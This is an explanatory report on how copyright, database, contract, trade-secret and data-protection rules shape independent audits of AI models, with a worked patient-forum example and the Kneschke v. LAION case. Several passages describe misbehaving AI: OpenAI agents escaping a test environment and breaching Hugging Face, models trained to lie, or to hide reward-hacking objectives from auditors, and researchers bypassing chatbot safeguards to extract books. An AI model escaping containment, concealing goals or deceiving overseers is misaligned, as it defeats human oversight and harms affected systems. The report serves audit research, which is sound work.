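# How Data Property Rules Affect Independent Audits of AI Models

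## What does an outside auditor need, and who can refuse it?

An AI audit is a systematic check of what an AI model does, contains or learned from, against a stated question or standard. Developers audit their own models. Independent auditors work outside the developer and include academics, journalists, and non-profit and commercial evaluators.

An independent auditor rarely owns what the audit requires. The developer holds the model and its training data, meaning the text, images and other material from which the model learned. Authors hold copyright in much of that material, and the websites that first published it have terms of use. Any of them may be able to refuse access. They can do so under rules on copyright, databases, contracts, trade secrets and personal data, most of which legislators wrote for other disputes before today's chatbots existed. Some newer rules instead require companies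 to provide access. The European Union (EU), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore differ on who can refuse access and when companies must provide it.

### Audits and auditors

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in how much they demand. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a definition from a recent MIT Press book, in which an audit is any rigorous test of an AI system against claims, expectations or standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as a combination of verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. It also requires deep access to information the company keeps private. Most outside scrutiny of AI doesn't meet this second definition, since most third parties work from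 public documents and products. The first definition fits the legal question better, because a doctoral student who copies a website faces copyright issues however modest her audit is.

Independent auditors include university groups that audit models as research, non-profit evaluators such as METR that test what models can do, and commercial auditors that do similar work for a fee. Journalists also conduct audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that audited an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. These differences have legal consequences. The EU's copyright exception for scientific research, for instance, benefits organisations whose primary goal is research and which either work without profit or have a public-interest mission. A university easily fits that description, a newsroom hardly fits it, and a non-profit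 evaluator has to show that it qualifies.

An auditor can be outside the company and still not be fully independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. Under their criteria, evaluators also need the means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access were at most partially independent.

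### What an auditor may need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to an AI system into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the values the model computes while answering. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as the training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Researchers have begun to measure what the other two levels add.

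These levels all describe things the developer controls. An auditor may also need copies of outside material to compare with the model's answers, and someone else controls access to that material.

An auditor also needs freedom to publish. Developers who open their private files usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, which Brundage and colleagues warn give developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the result. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public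 information from their report.

### The patient forum

Suppose a non-profit team suspects that a chatbot learned its health answers from an online patient forum and repeats members' posts word for word. The documents of PatientsLikeMe, a real American forum for people living with illness, show the difficulties such a team would face.

The team first needs to copy the forum's posts. Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, distribute them and communicate them to the public, and even a very short text can qualify. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a legal guide for researchers who use social media data, cites the 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that eleven words could be enough if they express the author's own intellectual creation. The author of a forum post is usually the patient. Under PatientsLikeMe's *Terms and Conditions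 of Use*, members keep the copyright in what they write and grant the company a licence. Thousands of people could therefore object in theory, though few will ever hear of the copying.

The operator of a European forum also has a claim, because European Union law gives a separate database right to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. The maker can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of those contents, regardless of who wrote the entries.

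To refuse an auditor, a forum will probably rely on contract first, because it can write the terms itself. Contract law holds people to terms they have accepted, and PatientsLikeMe treats every visitor as having accepted its terms. These forbid scrapers and all other automated access, for any purpose, even though the company warns members in its *Privacy policy* that anyone, registered or not, can read their forum posts by default.

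If the posts sit behind a log-in page, laws against circumventing the technical measures that rightholders use to protect their works may also apply. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Copyright Directive, keeps that protection but provides that such measures should not prevent anyone from enjoying the exceptions it creates.

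Finally, data protection law governs almost anything one can do with information about an identifiable person. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers public posts and requires stronger safeguards for health data. A patient or a regulator can invoke it. A copyright exception is no defence, because the two bodies of law operate independently, as Oh and colleagues stress.

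Chiauzzi and Wicks, who both worked for PatientsLikeMe and acknowledge the conflict of interest, recount four disputes in *Digital Trespass* (2019). In 2009 the market researcher Nielsen copied about 5% of the discussion on the mood disorder forum before staff noticed, suspended the account and demanded that it stop. Some years later, computer scientists at an Asian university harvested data on more than 5,000 users. When the company complained, the organisers of the conference that had accepted their paper at first declined to retract it, partly because they were unsure that anyone had broken a law. The organisers agreed to retract it after the company traced more than 50 automated accounts and they concluded that the researchers had been untruthful. A forum can therefore get a study withdrawn without suing.

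**Querying the model.** Here the developer can refuse, again under contract, because it sets the terms of the account and can close it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access and facing legal threats. This audit would be easy to notice. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the same prompt may need hundreds or thousands of runs before some of them yield a protected text verbatim. Developers have reason to watch for such traffic because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, others can use query access alone to extract training data, imitate a model or defeat its safeguards. If the team works around a usage limit or a content filter, the developer may also claim that it broke a technical lock, though whether such controls legally count as locks is debatable.

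How much auditors can learn by querying a model depends on what data they have already copied. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reports tests on language models trained on patients' notes. When the prompt contained only public information, on average 4.8% of the generated note matched that patient's training notes word for word. When the prompt included details of the visit, the main complaint and the history of the illness, the share rose to 85.6%. A team trying to get a chatbot to complete forum posts would likewise do best to prompt it with the openings of real posts, so it needs copies of those posts first.

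**Asking for the training data.** Seeing the training data would settle much of this, so the team asks the developer for it. The developer will probably refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Developers may well say that how they choose and prepare training data meets this definition. Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets and privacy as the reasons companies give for resisting auditors in general.

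The developer can also cite other people's rights as grounds for refusing. Handing over the posts would involve making new copies of patients' writing and disclosing facts about their health. If the developer obtained the posts under licence, its contract may also forbid it to share them. Oh and colleagues found such a clause in Reddit's terms for software developers. Even without these reasons, the developer can lawfully ignore the email unless a rule requires it to disclose the posts.

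The team then compares the chatbot's answers with its copy of the forum and finds that some match posts. A match does not by itself prove that the model was trained on the post, because a capable model can produce common phrasing without having seen it there. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced the last ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of passages it had never seen about 24% as often as it did for passages in its training data.

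Their remedy is a matched comparison. The team would collect control posts that cannot have been in the training data, for example posts written after the model's training ended, from the same forum and of similar length. It would then score every post by how readily the model generates it. For each suspect post it would calculate

*p* = (1 + number of control posts that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1),

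where *N* is the number of control posts. With 99 controls and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1%, the team may call a post memorised only if it outscores all 99. A post that fails may still have been in the training data. The test limits false accusations, and it cannot clear the developer.

Nobody can object to the arithmetic itself, but the patients and the forum can repeat their copyright and database objections to the copying it requires. The team must copy the control posts, and on Oh and colleagues' reading of EU copyright law, every cleaned or reformatted version of the collection also involves copying. Data protection law also requires the team to store the posts securely and delete them once they are no longer needed for the research. The developer can obstruct this step by not disclosing when training ended, because the team then can't be sure which posts are safe to use as controls.

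**Publishing excerpts.** Permission to copy a post for analysis does not imply permission to print it in a report, or vice versa. Quotation rules may cover a short excerpt, but a long appendix of posts would give the patients a copyright claim and a European forum a database claim. PatientsLikeMe's terms also forbid users to reveal identifying information about other members without their consent. If the team had signed a contract with the developer to get deeper access, the developer might also have a say over the text.

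Data protection is the hardest objection to meet. Chiauzzi and Wicks cite a study in which online searches traced verbatim Twitter quotations in journal articles to the individual user 84% of the time. In one of their own cases, researchers had printed a member's account of an HIV diagnosis, and a search inside the site quickly identified the person. The parties agreed to replace the passage with an invented one. Guidance for researchers commonly recommends paraphrase for this reason, but paraphrase is of little use to an audit that finds the chatbot repeating posts word for word. The team could publish the number and length of the matches and let reviewers inspect the texts under controlled conditions, but this would make the finding harder for anyone else to check.

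### Exceptions and access rights

If an audit team can already reach the material it needs but could be liable for copying it, a legal exception would help by making the copying lawful without the rightholder's consent. A team that can't reach the material would instead need an access right, which obliges a company to hand over or open up data or a system.

Article 3 of the European Union's Copyright Directive contains an exception that lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns or other information. The copying must be for scientific research, and the organisation must already have lawful access to the material. Content freely available online meets the access condition, so a qualifying team could copy the open part of the forum without infringing copyright or the database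 right. It would first have to get access to a members-only area before copying anything there. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?*, objects that the access condition makes researchers ask rightholders for the permission that the exception was supposed to make unnecessary, and lets those rightholders set the price and terms. The exception doesn't require anyone to supply material, so it doesn't give researchers access to the chatbot's training data, which is on the developer's servers.

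A researcher can also get access without an exception. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms. If a similar rule required the chatbot's developer to let the team search the training data on a company computer, the team could find out within hours whether the forum posts were there. The team might still need the patients' consent, or an exception, to take copies away.

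## What do training data and model internals add to an audit?

When a developer withholds a model's internals or training data, an auditor can still send the model more questions or spend more on analysing the answers. If that makes up for the missing access, a law protecting querying would be enough for many audits. Otherwise, auditors need a right to see the internals or the training data. Researchers have compared access to internals with extra queries in controlled experiments, while much of the evidence on training data comes from the few developers who publish theirs.

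### Internals or more queries?

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries she can make, and how much computing power she has for the analysis. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor could get from the audited model and returns a verdict. The size of the probe represented computing power. They trained a probe for every combination of the three resources and ran each combination 64 times. Combinations that score equally well show how much of one resource makes up for less of another, such as how many extra queries make up for one missing view of the internals. The scores are lower bounds, since a better probe might do more with the same resources.

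A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the final answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output and working back towards the input.

In the first task the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

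Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |,

where *f*(*x*) is the model's yes-or-no prediction for person *x* (1 or 0) and *A* marks the group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding unfairness in some and penalising it in others so that the gaps would vary. The probe then saw between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and a view of the internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising. A fairness gap is a fact about outputs, and the auditor's main difficulty is seeing enough of them.

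The second task dropped the assumption, made in every black-box audit, that the auditor receives the model's answer to the question they asked. A dishonest developer could return the answer to a different question. In the experiment, the developer picked the most similar input on which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and returned that response instead. The probe had to tell honest responses from swapped ones.

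Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Probes given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output then added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries improved scores up to about 100 per model, but only for probes given more than the prediction.

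So no number of queries would have exposed this kind of cheating. Access to internals only partly solves the problem, because the auditor usually sees them through the developer's own systems, and a determined developer could falsify the internals too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping one output, provided the auditor checks for consistency across many samples.

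The third task used four real language models with public weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The data came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction has told the model to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

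Here one hidden layer improved the probes more, on average, than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers reached an AUROC of 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.98, and each further layer added at most 0.01. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

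The average hides a good deal of variation between the models, as the AUROC for each one shows.

| Audited model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Most of the hidden layer's advantage over extra transcripts comes from Qwen. On Mistral the extra transcripts helped more, and on Gemma the two helped about equally. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing one model could easily choose the wrong one for the next. The results in the left-hand column also depend on the auditor seeing word probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. With the reply text alone, 3,000 transcripts gave an average of 0.86.

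The detectors were also much worse at catching types of lies that were absent from their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, models that chose a wrong option when the user voiced harmful intent, and models that misdescribed their own character. Even with full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-option lies, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. With full access, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 slightly lowered the average on the new lies, from 0.70 to 0.67. The probes had probably learned features specific to one type of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, and more examples made them fit that type more closely.

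The need for labelled examples of dishonesty seriously limits the case for internals, because an auditor of a commercial model seldom has examples of the kind she is looking for. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five input features, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for a chatbot.

Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean queries. None of their probes used a model's training data, which they leave to future work. Their finding that data can sometimes replace access is therefore about asking more questions, and it has no bearing on whether a developer should open its training data.

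### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al.) describes the best-known test that did involve training data, a game that researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. They gave a model a bad objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

The motive was to exploit quirks in reward models, which developers often use to score a model's answers during training. The model in training learns to give answers that score well, so if the reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, the trained model may learn to add chocolate. Marks and colleagues fed their model invented documents describing 52 such quirks, then trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal why. A user would see odd habits with no obvious connection, and to win, a team had to find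 what connected them.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to the samples of training data. The game alone can't establish that, because the fourth team also lacked the weights, and one team is a small sample.

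Anthropic later tested whether an auditor could read a model's motive from its internals without the training documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools for reading internals that won the game in earlier experiments did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to those documents. Anthropic's new tool uses two more copies of the audited model. One turns the numbers inside the model into a passage of English, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that passage. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, on the theory that a passage must capture what the numbers encode if they can be rebuilt from it.

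Auditors who had this tool but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. Internals can therefore sometimes reveal what an auditor would otherwise need the training data to discover. Anthropic also warns that the English descriptions sometimes contain invented details and that the method is expensive. The method starts from copies of the model, so an outside auditor would need either the model's weights or the developer's help to use it.

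Auditors have reason to want such tools even when the training data is available because, as Anthropic points out, the documents that cause a bad motive may be extremely rare in the data, or no specific documents may cause it.

Outsiders can now examine a similar case themselves. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Before the final round of training, which taught the model to conceal its objective, an automated interrogator could often get the model to admit it. Afterwards the model almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. Two less direct ways of questioning, which had occasionally worked on Anthropic's original model, also failed.

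The researchers then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature was active when the model added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, all quirks from the invented documents. It was also active on the documents themselves. This suggests the model had linked its separate habits internally. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they found the feature by running the model on prompts from its own training data. They say they are unsure whether it would have led an auditing team to the answer.

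Single cases like this don't show how often internals help. To measure that, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a country, and had learned not to admit it. An AI agent acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

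The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It had a helper model write a wide variety of prompts and collected the audited model's responses. Tools that read or altered the internals did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the milder form of concealment training, but they made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

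Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed even when its tools brought up the right evidence, because it ignored the evidence, lost it among irrelevant output or drew the wrong conclusion. A more skilled auditor might therefore get more from the same internals. None of the tools let the agent search the training data, so AuditBench doesn't show how much that would have helped. A chatbot account may not be enough for an audit, even though black-box tools succeeded in AuditBench, because some of those tools send the model raw text outside the usual conversation format, which consumer products generally don't permit.

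### Audits of open training data

When a dataset is published, auditors can examine it directly instead of inferring its contents from a model's behaviour. The clearest example is LAION-5B, a collection of nearly six billion web links to images, with captions, which developers used to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. A photographer has sued LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, over the copying involved.

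In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image dataset LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Nobody could inspect billions of pictures by hand, and possessing illegal ones is a crime. Thiel instead used the dataset's safety scores to select suspicious links, then submitted them to a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped confirm 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprint matching mostly finds images that the authorities already know about and many old links no longer worked.

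LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset's links against lists from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 links. For the eight months in between, other auditors had no official copy to examine. The withdrawal also didn't change models already trained on the images. Still, an outsider found the problem, and LAION removed the links he had confirmed. An image generator trained on secret data might have the same problem, but no outsider could run the same check.

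Researchers have checked text collections more broadly. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) built tools to search and count the contents of large text collections. They applied them to ten collections, including several that developers had used to train well-known language models, and looked for duplicates, toxic language, personal information and questions from standard tests. About half the documents in RedPajama, a collection meant to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. Several popular tests also appeared in the collections. This matters for audits of a model's abilities because a model may score well on a test if it has already seen the answers. An auditor without the data can suspect this but will usually struggle to show it.

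OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, connects such a collection to a working chatbot. When one of the institute's OLMo models answers a question, the tool finds long passages of the answer that occur word for word in the trillions of words of the model's training data, and displays the source documents within seconds. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. But if the suspect chatbot were an OLMo model, the team with the patient forum could settle its main factual question, whether a suspicious sentence was in the training data, and see where the sentence came from.

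### Guessing what was in the data

For most commercial models the team would have to infer this from the model's behaviour, which researchers call membership inference. The basic idea is that a model finds familiar text less surprising. For a text of *T* tokens, the auditor computes the average surprise, or loss:

loss(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the loss falls below some threshold, she concludes that the text was in the training data. This needs token probabilities, so it is easiest with open weights.

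A low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. A competent model will have a low loss on "Take the tablets twice a day with food" even if that sentence was not in its training data. More refined methods therefore compare the loss with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested the main methods on models with public training data, where the answers could be checked. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. The models had been trained on most texts only about once, among a huge number of others, and texts outside the training data often overlapped heavily with texts inside it.

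Even with a method that appeared to work, it would be hard to prove that a model was trained on the suspect posts. The matched comparison by Cooper and colleagues needs control posts that differ from the suspect ones only in that the model wasn't trained on them. Posts written after training ended don't quite fit, because they mention newer drugs and events, and because a forum's members and habits change. A model may assign higher probability to the older posts just because they resemble the rest of its training data from those years. Duan and colleagues found that some earlier successes of membership inference came from such differences in date.

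*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that proof would require a comparison with the same model trained without the disputed text, which only the developer could produce. This conclusion is too pessimistic for some purposes. A weak signal averaged over thousands of posts may justify a regulator in asking questions, even if it would not persuade a court. But membership inference is very poor evidence of whether a model was trained on one patient's post.

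A rightholder can avoid the problem by hiding marks in documents before publishing them. In the method described in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), each mark is a sequence of invisible characters in two parts, a cue and a reply, and the visible text stays unchanged. If a model responds to the cue with the reply, it has probably learned from the marked documents.

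The method gets its comparison set from a lottery. A trusted body gives the owner *K* possible marks, and the owner picks one at random, uses it, and keeps the others unpublished. At the audit, she tests all of them and ranks them by how often the model supplies the reply. If the model never saw the documents, the mark she used is no more likely to come first than any of the others. When she makes an accusation only if it ranks among the top *k*, the chance of a false one is therefore at most

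*k* / *K*.

If one of 100 marks is chosen at random and placed in the data, and the test requires that mark to rank first, a model that never trained on the data has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. The unused marks are a better comparison than later forum posts because they differ from the used mark only by chance.

An audit can also miss a model that learned from the marked documents. If one prompt has a chance *p* of drawing out the reply, and the auditor tries each of *X* passages *λ* times, the probability of a miss is (1 − *p*)^(*λX*). Even at *p* = 0.01, ten tries on each of 30 passages would reduce that probability to about 5%. In the experiments, the method detected 96.7% of the cases in which a model had learned from marked documents and produced no false positives. It worked with as few as 40 marked documents making up 4% of the collection. The marks also survived publication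 on four websites, including Wikipedia and GitHub, and six standard procedures for cleaning training data.

Li and colleagues tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection. They did not test the initial training on trillions of words, where 40 documents would be a far smaller share. They also assume that the developer does not deliberately try to remove or forge marks. Documents must be marked before a model trains on them, so the operator of the patient forum could mark future posts, but marking cannot help the audit team check posts that the chatbot may already have learned from.

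### Memorised text

A model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data, which shows that it was trained on them. Open weights make this much easier to measure, because an auditor can directly calculate the probability that the model will produce a passage. Without access to the weights or token probabilities, she can only repeat the prompt and count how often the passage appears.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this advantage in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the next 50 would match the original exactly. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But for 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of continuing the passage word for word. Interpreting this result doesn't require a comparison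 set, because a model doesn't produce 50 specified tokens by luck in passage after passage of a novel.

Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* that outputs alone can sometimes be enough. They tested four commercial models that were already ageing when the paper appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced about 77% and 70% of the same novel nearly word for word, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced almost the entire text of some books, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue and reproduced only about 4% of the novel.

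Li and colleagues object that verbatim reproduction is hard to elicit and, as evidence, has no controlled error rate. The second objection is strong for short passages, as Cooper and colleagues' experiment with OLMo showed, but much weaker for whole chapters of a novel. Even then, a memorised chapter of *Harry Potter* doesn't show which source the developer used, because the text appears online in pirated copies, quotations and fan sites. To find out whether a company had trained on a particular pirate library, an auditor would still need the company's records.

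A failed extraction doesn't prove that the developer left a text out of the training data. Models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears only once in their training data, so extraction works best on famous books and worst on obscure writing. A patient's post about side effects may exist on only one page of one forum. A chatbot could have been trained on that post and never reproduce a line of it, and the audit team could then find out only by searching the training data.

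## Does European copyright law let auditors copy protected works?

An auditor who wants to compare a chatbot's answers with forum posts, news articles or novels has to copy them first. In the European Union, two exceptions for text and data mining in the Copyright Directive can make this lawful without the rightholders' permission. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone, unless the rightholder has reserved the right to mine. EU countries have written both exceptions into their own laws with some differences. In Germany, where several of the important cases come from, they are sections 60d and 44b of the Copyright Act.

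Software that checks whether a chatbot's answers match forum posts seems to fit the directive's definition of mining, although the directive was not written with AI audits in mind. The definition doesn't cover a person who copies posts only to read them.

### Article 3 and Article 4

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
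| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Material | Works and databases, but not computer programs | Works, databases and computer programs |
| Access | The organisation must have lawful access | The material must be lawfully accessible |
| Opt-out | None | Yes, by an express reservation, such as a machine-readable one for online content |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Can be enforceable |
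| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including checking results, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |
| Sharing copies | Left to other exceptions in national law | No permission to share |

The storage rules matter to auditors because a developer may dispute an audit months after publication. Under Article 3, a university can keep its copies and rerun the comparison. An auditor who relied on Article 4 may keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and German law expressly requires deletion afterwards. She could argue that a rerun is more mining, so she still needs the copies. That seems reasonable while a dispute lasts, but it would hardly justify a permanent archive.

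Both articles allow copying, but neither allows anyone to publish or share the copies. The directive's preamble leaves peer review and joint research to an older exception for scientific research, which EU countries may choose whether to adopt. Germany lets non-commercial researchers make their copies available to a limited group for joint research, and to individual outsiders who check the quality of the work, but only until the joint research or the check is finished. A second auditor working under Article 4 would have to copy the material from the web herself, and by then some of it may have disappeared.

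Article 7 makes contract terms that conflict with Article 3 unenforceable. It does not do the same for Article 4, so a website's ban on mining can bind a commercial auditor who has agreed to it. Even under Article 3, rightholders may take measures to protect the security and integrity of their networks, but only those needed for that purpose.

University researchers can't always use the more favourable exception in Article 3. It doesn't cover computer programs, so a laboratory testing whether a coding assistant has memorised other people's software must use Article 4 and respect rightsholders' reservations like everyone else. Open-source licences will often permit the copying anyway.

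### Four auditors

A university laboratory qualifies most easily, because the directive names universities in its definition of a research organisation. Industry funding does not normally change this. The university would lose its status only if a company both had decisive influence over it, for instance as a shareholder or member, and enjoyed preferential access to the results. A developer that pays for a single audit falls well short of meeting this test.

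A non-profit evaluator's right to copy protected works depends on whether research is its primary goal. An organisation that designs tests and publishes its methods and results has a good claim, while a campaign group that runs an occasional experiment probably doesn't. An evaluator that mostly tests models confidentially for their developers is somewhere in between, and would be wise to get legal advice before copying anything on a large scale.

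A commercial audit firm that pays dividends falls outside Article 3, although a research company that put all its profits back into its research might qualify. The audit firm can still mine works for paying clients under Article 4, as long as it respects reservations. It can also assist a university, since the preamble allows research organisations to rely on private partners and their tools, but the research would have to be the university's own. A firm that only used a professor's name for a client's project would be taking a considerable risk.

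Freelance journalists have the weakest legal position. Article 3 covers only organisations, so it excludes a journalist working alone even if she uses the same method as the laboratory and publishes for the same public. German law extends its research exception to individual researchers with non-commercial purposes, but a reporter who sells her story would struggle to show that her purposes are non-commercial, so she is left with Article 4. The exceptions for quotation and news reporting may help her publish an excerpt, but they were not designed for copying a whole website. Her safest course is to find a university that wants to do the study with her.

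### A photograph in the LAION dataset

In the leading case on both exceptions, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit association behind the image dataset LAION-5B, over one photograph. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the German Federal Court of Justice's announcement, describes the facts. LAION started with an American dataset of web addresses and image descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and dropped those that didn't match well enough. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the rest, without the images.

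One of the downloads was a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a picture agency's website. The agency had banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sought an injunction against the copying done during this check, so the case isn't directly about training an AI model.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It applied the research exception, reasoning that building a dataset may yield no knowledge by itself but still counts as research if the aim is to gain knowledge from it later. LAION gave the dataset away, which suggested a non-commercial purpose. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but the court found he had not shown that any company had decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The court did not have to decide whether the general exception also applied, but it remarked that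 a reservation in ordinary language might well be machine-readable, because software can now interpret ordinary language.

Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that LAION could rely on both exceptions. It agreed that building the dataset was research, since LAION had followed a methodical and verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. The dataset was open to everyone, not only to commercial developers. This part of the ruling helps non-profit evaluators who publish their tests, because a company's later use of a published test should not disqualify them from the research exception.

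The ruling's treatment of mining is also useful to auditors. The court held that checking whether a picture matches a description counts as mining because it produces information, whatever anyone later does with the dataset. An auditor who compares a chatbot's answer with a possible source is doing something very similar.

The appeal court took a stricter view than the regional court of whether the agency's ban was machine-readable. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a law firm's summary, the court accepted that the law prescribes no particular format but required that machines be able to understand the reservation. The agency's ban was in ordinary prose and did not mention text and data mining. The court found that software in 2021 could not interpret the wording to work out that the ban covered mining.

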